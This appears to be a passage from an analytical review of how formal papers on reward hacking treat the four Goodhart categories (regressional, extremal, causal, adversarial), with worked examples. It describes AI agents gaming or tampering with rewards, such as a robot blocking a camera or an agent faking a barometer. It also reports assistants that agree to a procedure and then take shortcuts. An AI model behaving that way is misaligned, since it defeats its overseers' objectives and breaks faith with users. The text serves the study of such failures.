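Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy paper provides "four distinct mechanisms by which systems overoptimize for an objective", then turn to incomplete contracts. They don't mention the mechanisms in their theorems. The section containing their main theorems is headed "Overoptimization". They may have taken the word from Manheim and Garrabrant, who use it in the first sentence of their abstract, but it is an obvious choice.

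In the full version of their paper, Skalse and colleagues attribute Goodhart's law to Goodhart and add that Manheim and Garrabrant list four mechanisms behind it. They cite the taxonomy paper again in a remark about scholars who object to metrics in general. There they use it, alongside Goodhart's 1975 paper, as a source for the law, and almost any account of the law would have done as well.

Karwowski and colleagues ask in their introduction what types of failure to expect from a misspecified proxy, and they say that reinforcement learning largely lacks rigorous answers to such questions. Their citation of the taxonomy paper is the most surprising one, because Garrabrant's categories are an informal answer to this question, yet they cite the paper only as a work that elaborated on Goodhart's law. They treat "Goodharting" as a single failure mode, and near the end they suggest that "there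 may be other distinctive failure modes" for others to study.

Karwowski and colleagues similarly cite Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* as evidence that reinforcement learning can be susceptible to Goodharting in certain situations. Ashton studies agents that try to influence something that is correlated with their goal but doesn't reliably cause it. In a simple example, an algorithm that learns off-policy (from behaviour other than that of the policy it is improving) made this mistake, while one that learns from its own current behaviour did not. Karwowski and colleagues don't mention that the error is a causal one.

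Laidlaw and colleagues list the taxonomy paper among works that "establish theoretical models of reward hacking" as a special case of Goodhart's law. They use this description loosely, since the list also includes a 1984 reprint of Goodhart's own paper on British monetary policy, which has no model of reward hacking. Readers can therefore infer little from the list about what Laidlaw and colleagues took from each work.

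Searching the papers for the names of the categories would be misleading, because some papers use the same words in other senses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "adversarial" to mean that a result holds in the worst case, and Karwowski and colleagues use "causal" in the name of a training method, maximal causal entropy.

### How much a short citation can show

A one-line citation shows that the authors knew of a work by the time they finished writing and thought it relevant. It doesn't show how closely they read it, or whether they read it before they had their main idea. Many researchers write the related-work section last.

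Deleting the sentence that cites the categories would leave every definition, theorem and experiment unchanged in all four papers. Some of their other citations are necessary to the technical work. For example, Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards with the projected angle. It belongs to a family of measures that Skalse and others described in a separate paper, and Karwowski and colleagues rely on that paper for the angle's properties. The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition to determine the set of rewards to train against.

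The two versions of the 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues offer a little more evidence that the four mechanisms played no part in working out the definition. The workshop version already has the full definition and the main theorems, but it cites the taxonomy paper only for Goodhart's law; the sentence about the four mechanisms is in the longer version. However, the workshop paper is only a few pages long, so the sentence may have been left out for lack of space.

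The taxonomy could still have influenced the papers without affecting their mathematics. Someone might read it, decide the subject deserves a formal treatment, and then write a definition that doesn't draw on the four categories. We can't tell from a reference list whether this happened or whether the person found the taxonomy while looking for related work.

### The 2017 post and "Krakovna, 2019"

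Garrabrant's original forum post is missing from the reference lists of Skalse and colleagues, Karwowski and colleagues, and Laidlaw and colleagues. This is more likely because the 2018 paper had replaced the post as the standard reference than because the post was informal. Laidlaw and colleagues cite several blog posts, and Skalse and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's 2019 post distinguishing narrow from ambitious approaches to learning human values, which appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The citations therefore can't show whether an author first learned the categories from Garrabrant's post or the 2018 paper.

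One of those blog posts, which Laidlaw and colleagues cite as "Krakovna, 2019", is *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, published in August 2019 by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. ("Krakovna et al., 2019", which they also cite, is a separate paper on penalising side effects.) The post maps problems in specifying an AI system's objective onto Garrabrant's categories, so it is a much clearer example of using them than the paper that cites it.

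### Economics, earlier AI safety work and lists of examples

The formal papers draw more on other sources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell devote a paragraph to the economics of incomplete contracts, matching the causes of gaps in contracts with designers' errors, sources of value that are hard to measure, and high engineering costs. They use this comparison to explain why the proxy leaves attributes out.

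Another source is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues that helped make "reward hacking" a standard term. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this term and "negative side effects", which are the names of two of the paper's five problems. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the paper, a 2010 textbook and two of the 2022 papers when they explain what reward hacking is.

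*Concrete Problems* also describes Goodhart's law in terms close to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. A designer picks an objective that seems highly correlated with success at the task, and the correlation breaks down under strong optimisation. For example, how much bleach an office-cleaning robot uses might normally be a good sign of how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Laidlaw and colleagues added the base policy, a precise measure of correlation and a threshold for harm. They could have got the basic idea from this passage, which appeared about a year and a half before Garrabrant's post, but the idea is also a common way to explain Goodhart's law, so they needn't have got it from any one text. Neither Skalse and colleagues nor Karwowski and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems*.

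The comparison between two reward functions is also older than the taxonomy. By August 2017, four months before Garrabrant's post, Tom Everitt and colleagues had presented a model in which an agent sees a reward that may be a corrupted version of the real one. Skalse and colleagues call the corrupted and uncorrupted rewards "exactly analogous" to the proxy and true rewards in their paper.

The formal papers also draw on collections of examples. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a list of specification gaming cases that Krakovna put online in April 2018. Skalse and colleagues cite the 2020 DeepMind article on the same subject, whose first author was Krakovna, as do Karwowski and colleagues. These collections probably matter more for writing a definition than a one-line citation suggests, because the definition has to cover the cases that people already call reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues,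 for instance, check that their definition covers such cases in five environments.

### From "gaming" to "hacking"

The 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues is cited under two titles. They presented it at the ICML workshop as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, and called pairs of rewards "gameable" or "ungameable". They explained in a footnote that "reward hacking" is sometimes a wider term that covers both gaming and *reward tampering*, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. The boat in the lagoon was gaming its reward, but it would have been tampering if it had rewritten the number on the scoreboard.

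The NeurIPS version replaced "gameable" with "hackable" but otherwise kept the same definition. Skalse and colleagues now describe tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They also argue that the line between gaming and tampering is "somewhat imprecise". If the state of the environment records the effects of tampering, a reward function can penalise it like any other behaviour. The wider name suits this view, although that may not be why they changed it.

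The change from "gaming" to "hacking" was incomplete. The PDF of Skalse and colleagues' paper in the conference proceedings has "Hacking" in its title, but the labels in its first figure still use "gameable". The paper's entry in the online proceedings has "Gaming" in the title and "reward hacking" in the abstract. Its page in the conference programme has the same mismatch, and the keywords there include both terms. The website probably kept the title from an earlier stage of submission.

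The confusion continues in later papers, which cite the 2022 paper under different titles. Laidlaw and colleagues use the title with "Hacking", while Karwowski and colleagues use the one with "Gaming", even though Skalse is an author of both the 2022 paper and theirs. A citation count that relies on titles could treat it as two papers. Karwowski and colleagues also use both terms in their own text, describing Goodharting as an instance of reward gaming and saying a few lines later that they analyse reward hacking.

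Skalse and colleagues give far more attention to a rival way of classifying failures, the distinction between gaming and tampering, than to Garrabrant's four categories. They describe the distinction, argue that it is imprecise, and explain how an existing formal model covers both sides. They mention the four categories in one sentence and don't say whether the new definition is consistent with them. They neither build on the categories nor reject them here, although this would have been a natural place to do so.

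### Authors who worked on both sides

Neither Manheim nor Garrabrant co-wrote any of the four formal papers, but some of the people who did had plenty of opportunity to come across Garrabrant's post, which had appeared on the same network of forums where they later presented their own work. Skalse is the first author of the 2022 paper and the last author of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski and colleagues, which came out of an Oxford programme in which Skalse was the mentor. A co-author announced that paper on the Alignment Forum in October 2023. Skalse later summarised the 2022 paper there in *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, the sixth post in a series on the theory of reward learning.

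Other people moved between informal classification and formal work as well:

- Krakovna was a co-author of the 2017 model of corrupted rewards, and later wrote both the list of examples and the post that applies Goodhart categories to specification problems.
- David Krueger was a co-author of the 2018 research agenda that distinguished reward gaming from reward tampering, and then of the 2022 paper that called the distinction imprecise.
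- Dylan Hadfield-Menell had written about incomplete contracts with Gillian Hadfield before using them in the model with Zhuang.

In the last two cases, the later paper discusses the earlier idea at some length, so the text gives evidence of a connection beyond the shared authors. Skalse's presence on the forum makes it more likely that Skalse knew the taxonomy well, but the text offers no similar evidence. The citations show only that Skalse knew of the taxonomy, and neither paper with Skalse as an author uses the categories.

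### What the referees asked about

NeurIPS published four reviews of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and none of them discusses the taxonomy. One referee mentions Goodhart's law, but only to point out that the bibliography prints it without a capital letter. On earlier work, one referee wanted the paper to cite research on eliciting people's preferences through questions and to connect its model of the human to existing models of choice. Another wanted it to cite work on learning rewards from human preferences and to explain more clearly how it differed from the research it cited.

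Two referees also named Stuart Russell as an informal source for the idea behind the model. One described the paper as an attempt to make concrete the ideas in Russell's book *Human Compatible* and related work. The other quoted Russell's remark about optimising only some variables. This is only weak evidence about the taxonomy, because the paper already cited it and the referees had no need to ask for a citation. But Russell's remark is much closer to the paper's first theorem than any of Garrabrant's four descriptions is, because it is specifically about variables that the objective leaves out.

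## What became of each category in the formal work

The brief citations don't settle what happened to the four categories, because a theory can include a mechanism without naming it. Some papers still use the regressional model, but they sort failures by how much damage they do. Parts of the extremal category appear in the geometry of two of the main papers and in the base policy of a third. The causal category has mostly merged into the general case. The adversarial category is missing from the main definitions, although economists have a version of it.

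### Regressional: one equation, sorted by damage

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same equation as Garrabrant's post. The proxy M equals the goal G plus an error ξ (the Greek letter xi), and in most of the paper the error is independent of the goal. Optimising means discarding every case whose proxy value is below a threshold, then raising the threshold. They look at the cases that remain and define three outcomes:

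- *Weak*: the correlation between proxy and goal falls to about zero, so further optimisation is useless.
- *Strong*: the correlation becomes negative, so further optimisation harms the goal.
- *Infinite*: the average goal falls without limit.

The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One proxy has an exponential error with a mean of 0.1. Another has a power-law error that is never below 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)⁴.

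| Proxy threshold | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

Over the whole population, the power-law proxy correlates better with the goal (0.99) than the exponential proxy does (0.94). But a proxy value above 5 requires an error of at least 4, whatever the goal is. With exponential errors, the weak case, such a value is about 22,000 times more likely when the goal is 1 than when it is 0, so a high proxy value is still good evidence of a high goal. With power-law errors, the strong case, it is only 2.4 times more likely.

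El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the cases may do harm, where ρ is the overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half. The rule seems too cautious. For the power-law proxy above, it gives a limit of 16 percent, although the average goal value keeps rising until only about the top 5 percent remain.

When the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation also goes to zero, but so slowly that the paper calls the effect very weak. When both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the thicker tail. If the goal does, selection pushes the correlation towards 1, because a huge proxy value then usually reflects a huge goal value. In the example with the infinite outcome, the error depends on the goal. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is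 thickest where the goal is worst, so a high enough threshold selects the worst cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption more generally and redefine the outcomes, again as the threshold rises:

- *No Goodhart*: the correlation stays positive and the average goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation goes to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum.
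- *Weak*: the average goal stays below some level short of the maximum.
- *Strong*: the average goal approaches its minimum.

"Strong" now requires a worse outcome than it did in 2024. The power-law proxy in the table was strong by the older definition but is weak by the new one, because the average goal only returns to 0.5, well above the minimum of 0. The new definitions also overlap. With normal errors, the correlation is positive at every threshold but tends to zero, so the same case counts as both benign and no Goodhart. Presumably the first definition should require the correlation to stay above a fixed positive value.

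For a normal goal and a normal error, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the outcome is benign whenever the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. The correlation only changes how fast the average goal grows with the threshold. For example, if the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5, the average goal at high thresholds is about 0.67 times the threshold when the goal and error are independent, 0.6 times when their covariance is 0.5, and 0.75 times when it is −0.25.

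Their other example is strong. The goal is exponential with mean 1, and the error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. With one choice of parameters (b = 4 and η = 1), the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.65. Selecting proxy values above 5 raises the average goal from 1 to about 3.5, but raising the threshold to 10 lowers the average to 1.1, and raising it to 20 lowers it to about 0.001. A thinner-tailed error makes this final decline faster, because an error of a given size then requires an even smaller goal. The reverse holds when the error is independent of the goal.

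These labels describe how bad the outcome is, not what caused it. Once the error can depend on the goal, M = G + ξ is no longer an assumption about noise, because every proxy equals the goal plus the difference between them. That difference might come from a faulty instrument, an omitted attribute or a lie. The equation even fits Garrabrant's ball, the standard extremal example. As the proxy approaches its limit of 5, the average value of the goal falls to 0, and because the goal could have been as low as −5, the outcome counts only as weak. The equation therefore no longer picks out one category. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention the taxonomy as an attempt to distinguish possible root causes, and their own division is compatible with it.

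Applying the labels to a real system requires knowing how heavy the tails are, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* nevertheless argues that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation. The theorems don't support that by themselves, because they give good outcomes for some distributions and bad ones for others. Nobody has shown which kind a general-purpose system has.

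### Extremal: the same edge in three places

Garrabrant's ball, the polytope of occupancy measures and the resource limit in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model all restrict the options available to a search. Once the search reaches the boundary of those options, it can raise the proxy further only by reducing something else.

The ball and the polytope are more alike than they look. In the ball example, the proxy and the goal are perpendicular axes, and two rewards at 90 degrees would give no initial rise in Karwowski and colleagues' model. The rise in Garrabrant's example comes from the correlation of 0.8 in the sampled points. Rescaling the picture along its diagonals until the cloud of points is round puts the proxy and the goal 37 degrees apart (the angle whose cosine is 0.8) and turns the ball into an ellipse.

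Steepest ascent from the centre of this ellipse gains 0.8 of the goal for each unit of the proxy. It reaches the edge at a proxy value of 3.9 and a goal value of 3.1. It must then follow the edge, and the goal falls to 0 as the proxy rises to 5. Random sampling gives nearly the same curve with a slightly lower peak, because the samples spread out inside the edge. A polytope's main geometric difference is its flat faces, which make the path bend at a few points instead of curving steadily.

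The recommender example also has a round boundary, but the robot starts on that boundary, so it slides along it from the beginning. The model's losses can grow without limit as the minimum values of the unmentioned attributes are lowered, whereas a fixed ball or polytope limits the loss in advance.

In describing the extremal category, Garrabrant also says that extreme worlds are rare and unlike those in which people checked the proxy. Neither formal model depends on this. In the two-state example, the path met an edge as soon as the agent had learned to avoid one bad action, which is not an unusual situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model contains no past observations, so no state can be more familiar than another.

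The second part is closer to the work of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose correlation and penalty both depend on the base policy's usual behavior. Their theorem doesn't involve an edge, and Karwowski and colleagues don't need unfamiliar states. The extremal category therefore combines two ideas that the formal papers treat separately, and either can cause problems on its own.

The formal models may have been developed independently of Garrabrant's category. The geometry of polytopes is textbook material, and Karwowski and colleagues cite linear programming papers from 1981 and 1989 for steepest ascent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reason from marginal utility and opportunity cost. Anyone who optimises under constraints is likely to come across this mechanism, even without reading Garrabrant's post.

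### Causal: every policy intervenes

The causal category depends on the difference between finding a high proxy value and producing one. An agent in an MDP always produces its proxy value through its actions. Its expected return includes the consequences of those actions, so comparing the proxy and true returns reveals any way of raising the proxy that does nothing for the true reward. A definition that compares returns therefore covers causal failures but doesn't distinguish them from the other categories.

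Recovering the difference would require comparing the true reward when a high proxy value happens to occur with the true reward when an agent brings one about. For a single action in a fully described state, these are the same, because the action has the same results whoever chooses it. Experiments with language models fit this. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Although best-of-n only selects among generated responses, the relationship between proxy and true scores was similar for both methods.

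The two differ when the agent cannot see something that matters. In Ashton's example, a dog must decide whether to wear a coat for a walk. It cannot see the air pressure, which determines the weather, but it can see a barometer that is right 90 percent of the time. It can go out with or without a coat, wait, or press a button that sets the barometer to high. The reward is 8 for going out in the sun without a coat, 4 for going out in the rain with one, and −8 for the wrong choice. Waiting or pressing the button gives a reward of −1.

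After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82 percent, and going out without a coat earns an average reward of 5.12. After the agent presses the button, the chance of sun is 50 percent, and the same choice earns an average of zero. Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. A2C, which learns from the policy it is currently following, learned in all ten runs to wait for a genuine high reading, and averaged 4.15. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, learned in all ten to press the button if the reading was low and then leave without a coat, and averaged 2.05. Trusting the barometer without waiting or pressing the button would have earned about 3.5.

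When the pressure was visible, neither algorithm pressed the button. Ashton suspects that DQN failed because its stored experiences don't include the previous action, so genuine high readings and faked ones get mixed together. Adding past states and actions to what the dog sees might solve the problem.

Ashton classifies this as metric manipulation, one of the causal kinds in the taxonomy paper. But the dog's reward is the true reward, and the proxy is the barometer reading, which the dog observes but isn't rewarded for. The formal definitions don't cover this failure. There is only one reward function, so there can be no hackable pair, and Laidlaw and colleagues' definition doesn't apply because the agent isn't optimising a proxy reward. The closest work is on exploitable world models, where the agent has the right reward but mispredicts the results of its actions. Ashton's own candidate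 for a causal failure in earlier AI research is of this type. An agent learned a model of the computer game Doom and sometimes found strategies that worked only in the model.

Where the agent does have a proxy reward, Skalse and colleagues' doubts about separating gaming from tampering are also a reason to merge the causal category with the others. On their view, a teacher who changes grades is just following a policy with a high proxy return and a low true return. In one of their examples, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. This could count as either gaming or tampering, because the robot left the camera alone but made its images misleading.

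However, the argument depends on the state recording the tampering. Ashton's dog failed because its state did not record whether it had pressed the button. If a designer's description of the environment leaves out whether a grade is genuine, no reward function based on that description can penalise faking the grade.

A causal failure can also occur when a system changes the conditions it was tested in, as the windmills in the taxonomy paper slow the wind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The designers test candidate algorithms on simulated users whose tastes drift too little. Across 100,000 candidates, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the best test score had a true score of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang link this poor result to the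 heavy tail of the error, so their severity scale covers this causal failure too.

Some later authors treat causality as unresolved. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, call it a central question in formalising Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes how a deployed model can change its own data, but leaves this effect out of its main argument because the research is too preliminary.

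### Adversarial: tool or opponent

None of the four main definitions includes a second agent with its own goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the terms "principal" and "agent", but their robot is designed only to maximize the proxy. Whether this omission is a gap depends on whether a trained agent itself counts as the second agent.

Manheim and Garrabrant give an example in which the category depends on that choice. They classify a teacher changing grades as metric manipulation, which is causal. A footnote adds that this assumes the teacher is the regulator, and that the same action is a different case if the teacher is an agent.

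Their formula for the cobra effect helps a little. The agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric:

G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

An agent trained from scratch has no earlier goal, so G_A0 is zero and the metric is its only goal. The boat in the lagoon could then be a cobra effect, since it found a source of points that its designers had not considered, or it could be the designers' own search reaching an unfamiliar state. It seems better to treat such an agent as a tool than as an adversary. Under the adversarial category, for instance, hiding the metric may help, but designers can't train an agent on a metric and also keep it from responding to that metric.

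The formula fits language models better, because they learn a great deal from text before anyone rewards them. Wang and Huang's model of AI evaluation has something like an old goal, since part of the agent's effort follows the principal's priorities. But because that goal matches the principal's, modeling an opponent would require an agent with a goal the principal doesn't want.

Economists have such models because people usually have their own interests. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people want a favourable prediction and will pay to alter their data. In the earlier example, a rule with a coefficient of 2 inflated every prediction by 1 point. With several characteristics and the same costs, the total inflation is a quarter of the sum of the squared coefficients, so coefficients of 2 and 1 give 1.25 points.

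Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. Hennessy and Goodhart show that this penalty is also justified when the cost of faking data is quadratic. But the usual penalties are wrong if the cost depends on the percentage by which people alter their data. If the costs are known, they propose judging each candidate rule on the data people would submit in response to it.

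This is a formal treatment of adversarial Goodhart, though it doesn't use the name and covers only prediction rules. Karwowski and colleagues cite it and say that their own work differs in being about reinforcement learning. They don't mention that their model also differs in having no people who try to influence the result. Majka and El-Mhamdi do acknowledge that they considered no malicious or adversarial players, and they say that real AI systems will face some.

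### Two papers that use the names

Gao and colleagues go through their results category by category, which none of the four main papers does. They measure how far training has moved a language model by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original model. Under reinforcement learning, the true score is roughly d × (α − β log d). They attribute part of the gap between the proxy score and the α term to regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the β term, which eventually makes the true score fall, to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones, and they doubt that their GPT-3-era models were capable of adversarial strategies. The case for attributing the β term to extremal Goodhart is fairly good, since they prove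 that normally distributed noise alone could not make the true score fall. But they didn't vary the mechanisms separately, so the division is an interpretation of two fitted numbers. Careless labelling doesn't explain the regressional part, because their artificial labels always favoured the response with the higher true score.

A paper can also use a category's name without its mechanism. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studies AI assistants that agree to follow a procedure, such as opening files one at a time, and then take a shortcut. Shin's first theorem covers training that rewards only what a model writes, when users also care about what it does. It states that if a policy has the best possible reward and its behaviour varies, another policy has the same reward and serves the user better. Shin calls this regressional Goodhart, formalised by Skalse and colleagues.

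The theorem doesn't fit that description, because it has no error term to select for. Its reward doesn't depend on behaviour. The case is closer to an incomplete objective, though without the competition for resources that makes omitted attributes decline. It isn't a hackable pair either, because the two policies tie on the proxy, and Skalse and colleagues don't count ties.

A tie also doesn't push training toward the worse policy. Predicting the shortcut requires another factor, such as its taking fewer steps. Shin's experiments suggest this. With the default wording, six models followed the procedure in none of the 60 sessions, but when Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose to 75 percent. Removing a tool wouldn't correct a noisy measurement, so treating the failure as measurement noise would have led to the wrong fix.

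### Does a definition need to name the cause?

The formal definitions leave out mechanisms for a good reason. If a proxy is unhackable on some set of policies, it is safe there whether the danger comes from noise, an extreme state, tampering or an opponent whose behaviour is part of the environment. A proof that dealt with the four categories one at a time would be longer and might miss a fifth, since Garrabrant claimed only that there were at least four. Laidlaw and colleagues' proof of a lower bound on the true gain also holds whatever made the proxy differ from the true reward.

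A general definition also helps when people disagree about how to classify a case, as with the robot and the camera, because they can still agree that the proxy return was high and the true return was low.

The reply is that whoever has to fix the problem needs to know which case it is, because the repairs differ. The head teacher picked a tutoring programme that produced large gains in test scores but little learning. Repeating the pilot with new pupils would expose a lucky result, but it would not help if the programme's long hours exhaust the pupils, because the new pupils would be just as tired. A new test would solve the problem if the head teacher had pupils practise the exact questions. If the company leaked the questions, a new test would help only until the company got hold of that one too. A definition that classifies all four cases the same way is correct each time, but the head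 teacher can't use it to choose a repair.

Gao and colleagues derive a similar difference from their formula. Suppose developers collect fresh human feedback and retrain the reward model k times, at equal intervals over the same total distance d. If the coefficients stay the same each time, the final true score rises by β × d × log k, and the α term doesn't change. New feedback would therefore reduce the extremal part of the loss but not the regressional part. If most of a developer's loss were regressional, a more accurate reward model would help more than additional rounds of feedback.

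The formal papers offer some remedies that work even when nobody knows what is wrong, such as restricting the available policies or stopping training early. These remedies can sacrifice a lot of reward, as Karwowski and colleagues found with their stopping rule. When the problem has been diagnosed, the fix may be simpler. Ashton's dog, for example, might need only a record of whether it had pressed the button.
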